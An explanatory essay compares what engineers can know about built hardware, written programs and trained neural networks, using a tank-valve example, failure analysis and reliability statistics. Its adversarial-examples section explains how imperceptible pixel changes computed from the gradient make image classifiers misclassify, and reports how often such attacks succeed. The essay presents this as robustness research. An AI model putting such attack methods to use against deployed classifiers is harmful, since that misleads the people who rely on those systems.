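# How Knowledge of Engineered Hardware Differs from Knowledge of Trained Software

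## Built hardware, written software and trained models

People who design bridges, engines and circuits can usually predict how the finished thing will behave. Physical law limits what a steel beam can do, and drawings and calculations record the reason for each of its dimensions. Physical law constrains the behavior of an ordinary computer program much less, but a person wrote its instructions and other people can read them. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, is a long mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by repeatedly correcting them against example data, and nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have not settled what people can still know about such a system before relying on it, or how they can know it.

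### One tank, three ways to protect it

Suppose a tank of liquid in a factory must stay below 90 °C. A mechanical relief valve can keep it below that temperature. In a common design, a capsule of wax sits in the liquid and expands as it warms. At the set temperature, the wax pushes the valve open and hot liquid runs out. The makers choose the wax, the spring, the metal and the width of the opening. They leave drawings, material certificates and a calculation of how much heat the escaping liquid removes. An inspector who has never met them can measure the parts, lower the valve into a heated bath and note the temperature at which it opens.

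A written control program does the job with a temperature sensor and a motorised cooling valve. The makers decide that the program will open the valve when the sensor reads 88 °C or more and close it once the reading drops below 84 °C. They leave the source code and, if they were careful, a list of requirements, a set of tests and a history of who changed which line and why. The inspector can find the 88 in the code and ask why it is not 87, and can work out on paper what the program does at 86 °C, which depends on whether the valve is already open.

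A trained controller uses the same sensor and cooling valve, plus a meter on the inflow, with a neural network in place of the rule. Its makers gather records of how skilled operators ran the tank. They choose the size and layout of the network and an error for training to reduce, such as the gap between the network's valve setting and the operator's. The inspector can go through the records, the training code, a log of the falling error and the file of weights, and can also feed the network any reading and see where the valve ends up. But the inspector won't find a fixed opening temperature like the rule's 88 °C. Without anyone having decided that it should, the network may open the valve at 86 °C when the inflow is slow and at 89 °C when it is fast.

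These devices differ in medium, which is physical or software, and in origin, which is human design or training. The relief valve is physical and designed, the control program is software and designed, and the trained controller is software and trained. Anyone who compares the relief valve directly with the trained controller changes both medium and origin, and cannot tell which accounts for the loss of knowledge. The comparison therefore needs the control program, which differs from the valve only in medium and from the trained controller only in origin. The fourth combination also exists, because an automatic search can produce physical devices.

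### How training sets the numbers

The smallest possible example has one weight. Take the formula y = wx and two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let the computer look for a good w. It needs a measure of how wrong a given w is, and the usual choice is the mean squared error: the gap between prediction and data at each point, squared and then averaged. For these points that comes to

½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

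and the slope of this curve at any w is 5(w − 2). Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural networks, moves w a little way downhill: it subtracts the slope times a step size, here 0.1. Start at w = 0. The slope is −10, so w rises to 1. There the slope is −5, so w rises to 1.5, then to 1.75, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. A person chose the formula, the data, the error measure, the starting point and the step size. Nobody wrote the 2.

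The result depends on all of those choices. With a step size of 0.4, w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. If the second data point is (2, 5) instead, w settles at 2.4, which predicts 2.4 and 4.8 and so misses both points. Training has still fully succeeded by the measure it reduces, because no other value of w gives a smaller mean squared error.

A large language model, the kind of network that produces text, is trained by the same procedure at a larger scale. Qwen3-235B, for example, has about 235 billion weights. The slope becomes a list with one entry per weight, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the whole list in a single backward pass through the formula. The error no longer forms a bowl with one lowest point. Many settings of the weights do about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting values and the order of the data.

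In the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The code for this can be short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a file of about 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a small model of the same family as ChatGPT. According to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, its data are 32,000 names and its tokens are the 26 letters and one boundary marker. A network that assigns equal probability to all 27 tokens has an error of ln 27, about 3.3, and one that assigns a probability of one half to the correct token has an error of about 0.7. *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* quotes Karpathy's description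 of the file as "the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The file contains nothing about which letters tend to follow which in a name.

Later training, or fine-tuning, starts from the weights produced by the first stage and uses different material. Developers may supply sample answers that people wrote, or they may have the model produce answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Fine-tuning may change every weight, and one weight can affect the answers to many inputs, so training on one input can change the answers to others. Suppose that w has reached 2 in the one-weight model and the developer wants a higher answer at x = 1, so trains further on the single point (1, 3). Three steps of size 0.1 bring w to 2.2, 2.36 and 2.488. This raises the answer at x = 1 as intended, but it also raises the answer at x = 2 from 4 to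 nearly 5, although the developer supplied no example there and did not ask for a change.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) writes that the design of a machine-learning model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". This matters for safety standards because rigorous methods for safety-critical software assume that engineers settle what a system does by the way they design and build it. If they settle only the learning procedure, they can follow the standard fully and still have no assurance about behaviour. Khlaaf therefore wants formal methods to extend to the history of the data.

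The line needs some qualification. A model's design limits what it can learn. For example, y = wx can only produce a straight line, however much data is used to train it. Large networks, however, are so flexible that knowing what they cannot learn provides little reassurance. Once the makers have fixed the design, the data, the starting weights and the order of training, they have also fixed the result, apart from the rounding effects discussed below, but they generally find out what that result is by running the training.

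### Is a trained model software?

Karpathy gave the best-known account of the change in his late-2017 essay "Software 2.0", which presents training as a new way of producing software. As ML in Production's *Machine Learning is Forcing Software Development to Evolve* summarises it, Software 1.0 is code that people write by hand in languages such as C++ and Python. Software 2.0 consists of weights, which people obtain by stating a goal and having a computer search through possible programs. Full Stack Deep Learning's 2019 lecture notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, add that 2.0 programmers label data while 1.0 programmers maintain the tools around the dataset. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, gives the example of Tesla, where Karpathy was then head of AI and where vision networks replaced hand-written C++ rules.

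In *AI Is Not Software*, David Manheim (2024) argues that calling a trained model "software" is misleading. The instructions in a written program fully determine how it fails, and a programmer fixes it by correcting the source code and rebuilding it. A trained model has no list of requested features, and nobody writes unit tests (small checks of single parts) before it exists. When it misbehaves, developers usually train it a little further or reword the prompt. They rarely return to the data and the training code, which are the nearest thing it has to source code. Manheim points out that wedding photographs are also stored on computers and nobody debugs them, so being on a computer does not show that a model is software.

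One reader objected that the weights are data, but ordinary software must still run to turn them into an output. This reader thought it sounder to conclude that some intuitions about software fail for some of the things software does. Another reader, gjm, suggested that an AI system is software roughly as a human being is chemistry. That description is correct but doesn't help answer most questions about why a person did something. In *Technologies and Terminology*, written a few weeks later with much help from Abram Demski, Manheim conceded that he had misstated the case and argued instead about whether calling AI systems software is useful. A hardware enthusiast could just as truthfully insist that all software is hardware, but would never have foreseen the profession of programmer. Manheim proposed the name "deepware" for the new category.

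The restated claim is much easier to accept, but the name matters less than knowing which habits carry over from written programs to trained ones. The most useful guide here is *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, an essay by the computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020). Petricek borrows the physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine that a concept means no more than the operations people perform with it, and asks what people do with programs. They run them, make them, try to understand them and verify them. He sees hardly any difference in running them, because in both cases a machine deterministically carries out a long sequence of instructions. People make programs either by writing logic or by training. With a written program, it should be possible to find somebody who knows, or once knew, why a line is there, while explaining one weight in a trained program would require going back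 through the entire learning process. Petricek considers verification laborious for written programs and "tricky" for trained ones, beyond checking that the arithmetic is right.

Petricek's remark about running contradicts the common explanation that trained models are hard to predict because they are random. Chatbots do give different answers to the same question, but most of that variation is deliberate. The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding program uses them to pick one at random. Developers can turn off this random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely token. Some variation remains even then. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero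 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Rounding causes this. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny discrepancy can reverse their order, and the texts differ from then on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four smaller models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. With 16-bit numbers, one model's score on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The competition has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers shift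 the score a lot; on a set of 500 problems, the same model's scores varied by about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

The two groups disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab quote that explanation and reject it as incomplete, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives the same bits every time. They attribute the change to the server, which processes several users' requests together in a batch and adds in a different order when the batch size changes. They have strong evidence for this, because all 1,000 answers came out identical after they rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards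 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the same approach was added to SGLang, a system for serving models. Even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), whose subtitle includes the words "Why Deterministic Inference Kills", acknowledges that identical outputs are technically possible, with trade-offs.

A trained model is a fixed function that ordinary code evaluates, and it can produce the same output every time if the operator accepts the overhead. Khlaaf lists non-deterministic behaviour among the reasons why hardware safety techniques fail for machine learning, and that part of the case looks weaker than it did in 2023. Even if the trained controller on the tank were perfectly repeatable, its inspector would not know at what temperature it opens the valve until someone tested it.

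### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states what a system must do, or must not do, for every input in a stated range. One for the tank might require the cooling valve to be fully open whenever the sensor shows between 88 and 150 °C. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system and its specification serve the purpose people wanted them for. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their formal definitions from a 1984 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

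In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification provides objective evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement, and validation shows that it works as its users expect in the place where they will use it. Verification applies to any end product, "whether built, coded, bought, or reused". NASA also warns that systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation. For example, if a fitter mounts the tank's sensor beside the cold inlet, the control program will open the valve at a reading of 88 °C, as specified, while the liquid on the far side is already at 95 °C. A trained controller using that sensor would fail the same way, and so would a relief valve mounted in the same place.

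The written program and the trained controller differ more sharply in how they can be verified. An inspector can check the program against its specification by following each branch of the code and confirming that none leaves the valve shut above 88 °C. The same specification can apply to the trained controller (for a chatbot, even writing one is hard), but the inspector has no branches to follow. A low training error does not show that the controller meets the specification, because the error is an average over the examples, while the specification covers every reading in the range. If good operators seldom let the tank reach 93 °C, and the records therefore hold few such readings, a controller can match the operators closely on average and still leave the valve shut at that temperature.

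Karpathy's more recent writing uses "verify" in another sense. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* gives his formula that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, and Software 2.0 what they can verify. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy explains that a task is verifiable if a system can attempt it repeatedly and an automatic process can reward each attempt. This property of the task makes training go well, but it provides scores only for attempts that someone has run. In contrast, an engineer who has verified the cooling valve's control program can say how it will respond to readings that the sensor has never shown.

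## Continuity and safety margins

An engineer can trust the tank's relief valve without testing it at every temperature. The usual reason is continuity, which means that a small change in a physical device's input causes only a small change in its output. The software engineer David Parnas based a well-known argument on this in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He believed that nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy, and he submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) reprints the essays, the first of which explains why software is generally less reliable than other engineering products.

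### Parnas's argument

Within a broad operating range, the parts of an analog system have infinitely many stable states, and continuous functions describe their behaviour. Parnas concludes that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. An engineer can therefore exclude surprises by analysing the system mathematically within its operating range and running tests to make sure that the parts stay in that range.

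Systems with separate states, such as a panel of switches, need a different method. Before computers, these systems had few enough states for engineers to test them all. Some circuits combine parts that have separate states with parts that vary continuously. For these, engineers list the few separate states and apply continuous mathematics within each one.

A computer has far too many states to test one by one, but Parnas points out that its chips can still be checked because they consist of many copies of small circuits. For example, a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts 2¹²⁸ different pairs (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), too many to test. But the simplest design is a row of 64 identical one-bit adders, each of which receives one digit from each number and a carry, so each has only eight possible inputs. An engineer who tests those eight cases and checks that each carry reaches the next adder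 knows what the circuit will output for every pair. Parnas writes that design errors in chips usually occur in the parts that don't repeat.

Software has many more states than the non-repeating parts of a chip, and seldom any reason to contain repeated parts. A program that stores just ten 32-bit numbers can be in 2³²⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Its behaviour can also jump when an input changes slightly. As the tank warms, the control program keeps the cooling valve shut at 87.9 °C and opens it at 88 °C. That jump is intended, but a stray line of code could shut the valve at exactly 91.3 °C, and tests at 91.2 and 91.4 °C would not reveal the error. Parnas concluded that this difference from other engineering is fundamental and that better technology will not remove it. He saw some hope in dividing programs into small modules and in using logic, which can handle functions that jump. In 1985,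 though, the logical expressions that described a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

### Two load tests and a safety factor

A cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at one end, shows what continuity provides when it works. If a load hangs from the free end, that end sinks by

deflection = FL³/(3EI)

where F is the force, L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. For a rectangular beam, I is the width times the cube of the height, divided by 12. A steel beam 2 m long, 50 mm wide and 100 mm high sinks by 3.2 mm for every 1,000 newtons, which is roughly the weight of 100 kg.

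Suppose an engineer hangs 1,000 newtons from the beam and measures 3.2 mm, then hangs 5,000 newtons and measures 16 mm. The engineer can now predict 9.6 mm at 3,000 newtons. This prediction relies on the theory of elasticity, which engineers have checked on a great deal of steel and which rules out a sudden dip at 3,000 newtons. Without the theory, the two measurements would not justify the prediction, since any number of curves pass through two points. The tests only have to confirm that the theory applies to this beam. A second reading of 20 mm would suggest that it does not, perhaps because the wall fixing is loose.

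Engineers can also use the formula to calculate the effect of an error in a beam's dimensions. A beam that is 10% too long sinks 33% further, because the sinking is proportional to the cube of the length, and a beam that is 5% too shallow sinks 17% further.

All this holds only while the steel springs back when unloaded. Ordinary structural steel stops doing so at a stress of about 250 megapascals, which this beam reaches at the wall under a load of about 10,400 newtons. If the engineer rates the beam for 5,000 newtons, it has a safety factor of about 2.1. The beam will then spring back even if the steel is 10% weaker than certified and a user hangs 30% more than the rated load. A safety factor protects against errors in the quantities the engineer considered, but it may do nothing against a kind of failure the calculation leaves out.

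### When structures surprised their builders

Physical structures have surprised their builders, so Parnas's first premise can't be right as it stands. Buckling is the simplest counterexample. If a steel ruler 1 m long, 30 mm wide and 1 mm thick is stood on end and pressed from above, crushing the steel would take about 7,500 newtons. Under a very light load the ruler shortens in proportion to the force, by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and two tests would confirm this linear relationship. But at about 5 newtons, the weight of half a kilogram, the ruler bows out sideways. Leonhard Euler found the formula for this critical load, π²EI/L², in the eighteenth century.

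Even here the behaviour is continuous. No real ruler is perfectly straight, and one that starts 1 mm out of line in the middle will be about 2 mm out at half the critical load, 10 mm out at 90% of it and 100 mm out at 99%. That last increase in load, of less than half a newton, adds 90 mm. But the curve becomes so steep that anyone who extrapolated from the early measurements would be badly wrong.

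The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 workers, when its lower members buckled. Bridge builders already knew Euler's formula for the load at which a column buckles. But the designers had underestimated the weight of the steel, and nobody had properly tested built-up members of that size, so they did not know how much load the members would have to carry or how much they could bear.

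The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, failed through metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly grow a crack although each load is far too small to break the part. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put the fuselage of another in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The stress near the corners of its openings was higher than de Havilland had calculated. The company had known about fatigue and had put a section of cabin through many thousands of pressure cycles, but it had first loaded that section to twice the working pressure to prove its strength. Investigators came to think that this overload had made the most stressed metal more resistant to fatigue, so the successful strength test had hidden the lack of a safety margin against fatigue.

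The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in the US state of Washington, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 65 km/h. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of much stronger winds, so by their calculations it had a large safety margin. They had not considered a different failure mode, in which a narrow, shallow deck twists in the wind, changes the airflow around itself and so twists further. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but designers had since stopped treating movement as a danger.

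Parnas's argument accounts for these cases because he requires engineers to keep components within their normal operating range. But the argument then depends less on continuity than he suggests, and more on knowing what that range is. That knowledge comes from theory and earlier accidents, and it lasts. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels, and what they learn about one deck helps with the next because steel and air keep behaving the same way.

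### Neural networks are continuous too

A neural network fits Parnas's first premise better than an ordinary program does. It multiplies, adds and applies simple functions such as max(0, x), which has a bend but no jump. These operations are all continuous, so the network they form is continuous too. Apart from tiny rounding steps, the trained controller's valve setting never jumps as the temperature changes. A classifier's scores don't jump either, although its final label can, because it depends on which score is highest. Networks also have a repetitive structure, like chips. But unlike the copies in a chip, which do identical work, each unit in a network has its own weights, so testing one unit reveals little about the others.

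If continuity excluded surprises, trained models would therefore be easier to trust than written programs. But a continuous function can be as steep as the buckling ruler, or much steeper. What engineers need is a sensitivity bound, a number K such that

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs in the range. The output then never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Mathematicians call the smallest such K the Lipschitz constant. For the cantilever it is L³/(3EI), or 3.2 mm per 1,000 newtons.

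The bound must also be small. Suppose an engineer knows that the trained controller's valve opening changes by at most 5 percentage points per degree, and finds the valve fully open at both 92 and 93 °C. At 92.5 °C, the valve must then be at least 97.5% open. At a fixed inflow, 63 tests at whole degrees cover the range from 88 to 150 °C to the same tolerance. If the best known bound is 50,000 percentage points per degree, the engineer needs about 620,000 tests. For a small controller with two or three inputs, an engineer can probably calculate a useful bound, and then Parnas's combination of analysis and testing works on a trained model much as it does on a beam.

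Larger networks are harder because the bounds of successive layers multiply. If each of ten layers can triple a change, the whole network may enlarge it by a factor of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated bounds for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. The true figure may be much lower, since one layer may reduce a change that the previous layer enlarged. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not prove that a tiny change can upset the network, although a small enough bound would rule this out.

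No known method can replace these products with exact values in reasonable time for every large network. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, also use an operation called self-attention to combine information from different tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that this operation has no sensitivity bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Limiting the size of the inputs restores a bound, but it grows with the square root of the length of the text, so a text 100 times as long has a bound 10 times as large.

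Developers can instead force the bound to be small during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this by limiting how far each table of weights could stretch its input after every training step. They compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on ordinary images. The one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly than the one with a bound of about 7,619 as they made changes to the images designed to cause errors.

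Language was much harder. A transformer with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is probably far above the true constant. Over a batch of about 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with this looser bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The model may therefore be quite steady, but an engineer can't show that from a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

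### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also showed in 2013 that image classifiers really are steep. Starting from an image that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied, and people could hardly see the changes. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

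Random changes did much less harm than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong left none correct. Szegedy and colleagues describe the learned functions as "fairly discontinuous". That can't be literally true, because they also calculate bounds on the functions' sensitivity, but for anyone who relies on Parnas's first premise, the practical effect is the same as if it were.

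A little arithmetic shows how invisible changes can have such an effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 in size and every number moves by 1/255, the smallest step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, the output moves by

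150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

This is enough to move the probability from 5% to 95% if the unit's output passes through the usual function that turns a score into a probability. If the same small steps go up or down at random, most of them cancel. With every weight 0.01 in size, the output then typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this linear unit to share its weakness. To test this, they calculated the direction that would increase the error for each pixel, then moved every pixel a fixed amount in that direction. This one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After they included such images in the training, a method called adversarial training, that error rate fell to 17.9%.

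The attack's success does not prove the theory behind it, which assumes that the network's function is linear around the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many different linear pieces of the function. The calculation for a single unit still shows that having very many inputs can be enough to cause the problem, whether or not this is the main cause in deep networks.

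Image classifiers have become more robust since then, but the robust ones are less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models that developers had trained to resist such attacks. The most robust one on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.12% when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 4/255. The attacks thus overturn about a fifth of its correct answers. The best ordinary classifier labels 91.0% of unaltered images correctly. The loss of accuracy has been shrinking, as robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% on unaltered images and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. No model in the survey is newer than 2024, so developers may be able to do better now. However, the 62.12% was measured against one standard set of four attacks, and only a proof of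 robustness would rule out a cleverer attack that lowers it.

Resistance to small pixel changes also does not guarantee that a classifier will label other images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures generated to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, the rate expected by chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time.

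This test was deliberately hard because the search looked for each classifier's own weak points. On the same pictures, 17 other robust models not used in the search agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Like the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which had a reserve against steady wind, robust classifiers have a measured margin against one kind of change and a weakness that the measurement did not cover.

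Newer models that accept both pictures and text have the same problem, because they process pictures through a similar kind of image network. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that they remain vulnerable to small changes in the picture. Training the whole model around a more robust image network raised its accuracy on questions about attacked pictures by an average of 11.7% compared with simply plugging such a network in.

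### Small changes to text

It is unclear what counts as a small change to text. A load of 3,000 newtons lies between 1,000 and 5,000, and a grey pixel lies between a black one and a white one, but nothing lies between the words "open" and "shut". A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the calculation from there on is continuous. But a user can't type the points between two such lists, so a bound on that calculation is hard to translate into a statement about text.

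Counting altered letters or words doesn't measure how much a text's meaning has changed. "Close the valve" and "Don't close the valve" differ by one word and require opposite actions, while a thorough paraphrase may change every word and require the same action. For photographs, developers could demand that a change too small to see never alter the label. No such rule works for text, because a model that always gave nearly the same answer to sentences one word apart would be useless. The answer should stay the same when the meaning does, but nobody can measure meaning the way an engineer measures force.

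Researchers therefore make changes that a reader would consider harmless and count how many answers go wrong. Some early chatbots were extremely sensitive to such changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a 2024 study of Llama-2-70B-chat, released in 2023. The model scored 9.38% with the worst wording of its instructions and 45.48 percentage points higher with the best. It was slightly more sensitive to wording than a version a tenth of its size, although it scored higher on average.

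The effect is smaller in recent tests but has not disappeared. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and altered spacing reduce accuracy by several percentage points even in the largest models it covers, and that leading commercial models are similarly susceptible. According to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), the relationship between a model's size and its robustness to rewording depends on the task, so developers can't count on larger models to solve the problem.

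Some researchers are looking for a way to relate changes in a prompt to changes in a model's output, as the cantilever formula relates load to deflection. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) calculates upper bounds on the effect of seven kinds of prompt change, including typing errors and paraphrases, in 11 models. In two of the model families, changes to the second half of a prompt mattered more in smaller models, and changes to the first half mattered more in larger ones. An engineer knows before lengthening a beam that its deflection will grow with the cube of its length, but the researchers had to run the models to find out which half of the prompt mattered more.

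## Random failures and design faults

The tank's relief valve may fail to open because its wax capsule has cracked with age. This is a random failure: wear, breakage or an outside disturbance causes it, and engineers can measure how often it happens. Other valves of the same model still work. But if the designer chose a wax that melts at 98 °C instead of 88 °C, every valve of that model will stay shut at 90 °C, even on its first day. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a fault in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Installing a new valve of the same model fixes the cracked capsule but not the wrong wax. The car-safety standard ISO 26262, which Khlaaf quotes, similarly defines a systematic failure as one whose cause can be eliminated only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar.

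### Failure rates and failure modes

Engineers find the rate of random failures by counting them. If 1,000 valves are in service for ten years and 20 of them fail to open, the rate is 20 failures in 10,000 valve-years, or 0.002 per valve per year. The inverse of that rate, 500 years, is the mean time between failures. It applies to valves that their owners replace before they wear out. It is not a valve's lifespan, since the wax may be useless after 20 years. The figure helps predict how the next valve will perform because that valve is made of the same materials and ages in the same way.

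To see where failures come from, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They take each part in turn, list the ways it can fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole device. For the relief valve, part of the list might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Wax capsule | Leaks | Valve stays shut and the tank overheats |
| Outlet | Clogs with scale | Too little hot liquid escapes and the tank overheats |
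| Spring | Breaks | Valve stays open and the tank drains |

If capsules leak at a rate of 0.0015 a year and outlets clog at 0.0005, the tank loses its protection at a rate of 0.002 a year, and a better capsule would help most.

### Two valves on one tank

An engineer who wants more safety can fit a second valve. Suppose that each valve has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of failing to open when the tank overheats. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one valve makes the failure of the other no more likely, both fail together with probability

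10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

This is how engineers build extremely reliable systems out of fairly ordinary parts. They can calculate how rare a double failure is from tests on single valves, without waiting for one to happen.

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects both valves at once, such as scale from the same hard water. The probability that both fail becomes

10⁻⁵ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

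which is about a thousand times higher. A third valve would reduce the independent figure to 10⁻¹² but leave this one at about 10⁻⁵, because the scale clogs all three. Engineers therefore work hard to keep redundant parts from sharing causes of failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA describe what this takes for computers. They think it reasonable to assume that hardware faults are independent if the machines have separate cases and power supplies, are electrically isolated and have enough shielding from their surroundings.

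### Software as pure design

This separation does not help against a fault in the program. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out or break, and that its faults are present from the beginning. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software "pure design". Its failures always come from mistakes in human thinking, so he considers the reliability theory developed for hardware irrelevant to it. If the tank's control program contains a stray line that shuts the cooling valve at exactly 91.3 °C, a second computer running a copy will do the same, so the probability that both fail equals the probability that one does.

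Software failures can still look random, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. If each input has a probability p of triggering a fault, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one reading a second and p = 10⁻⁸, the control program has a failure probability of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This probability depends on the tank as well as the program, because a tank that never gets above 91 °C would never trigger the fault.

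Since copies of a program share its faults, some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and the programs vote. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in any given hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

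### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of this assumption is a 1980s experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program. The program had to check radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

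Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. The published statistics imply that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0° and 180°, so rounding can make two different angles look equal. Others used an angle to test whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot that the angle can be either 0° or 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They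 do not blame the specification for these mistakes.

The experiment used students, one task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. An experiment that found no joint failures would prove even less. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour and fail together at 10⁻⁵ an hour. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and a tester who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, over 300 times too low.

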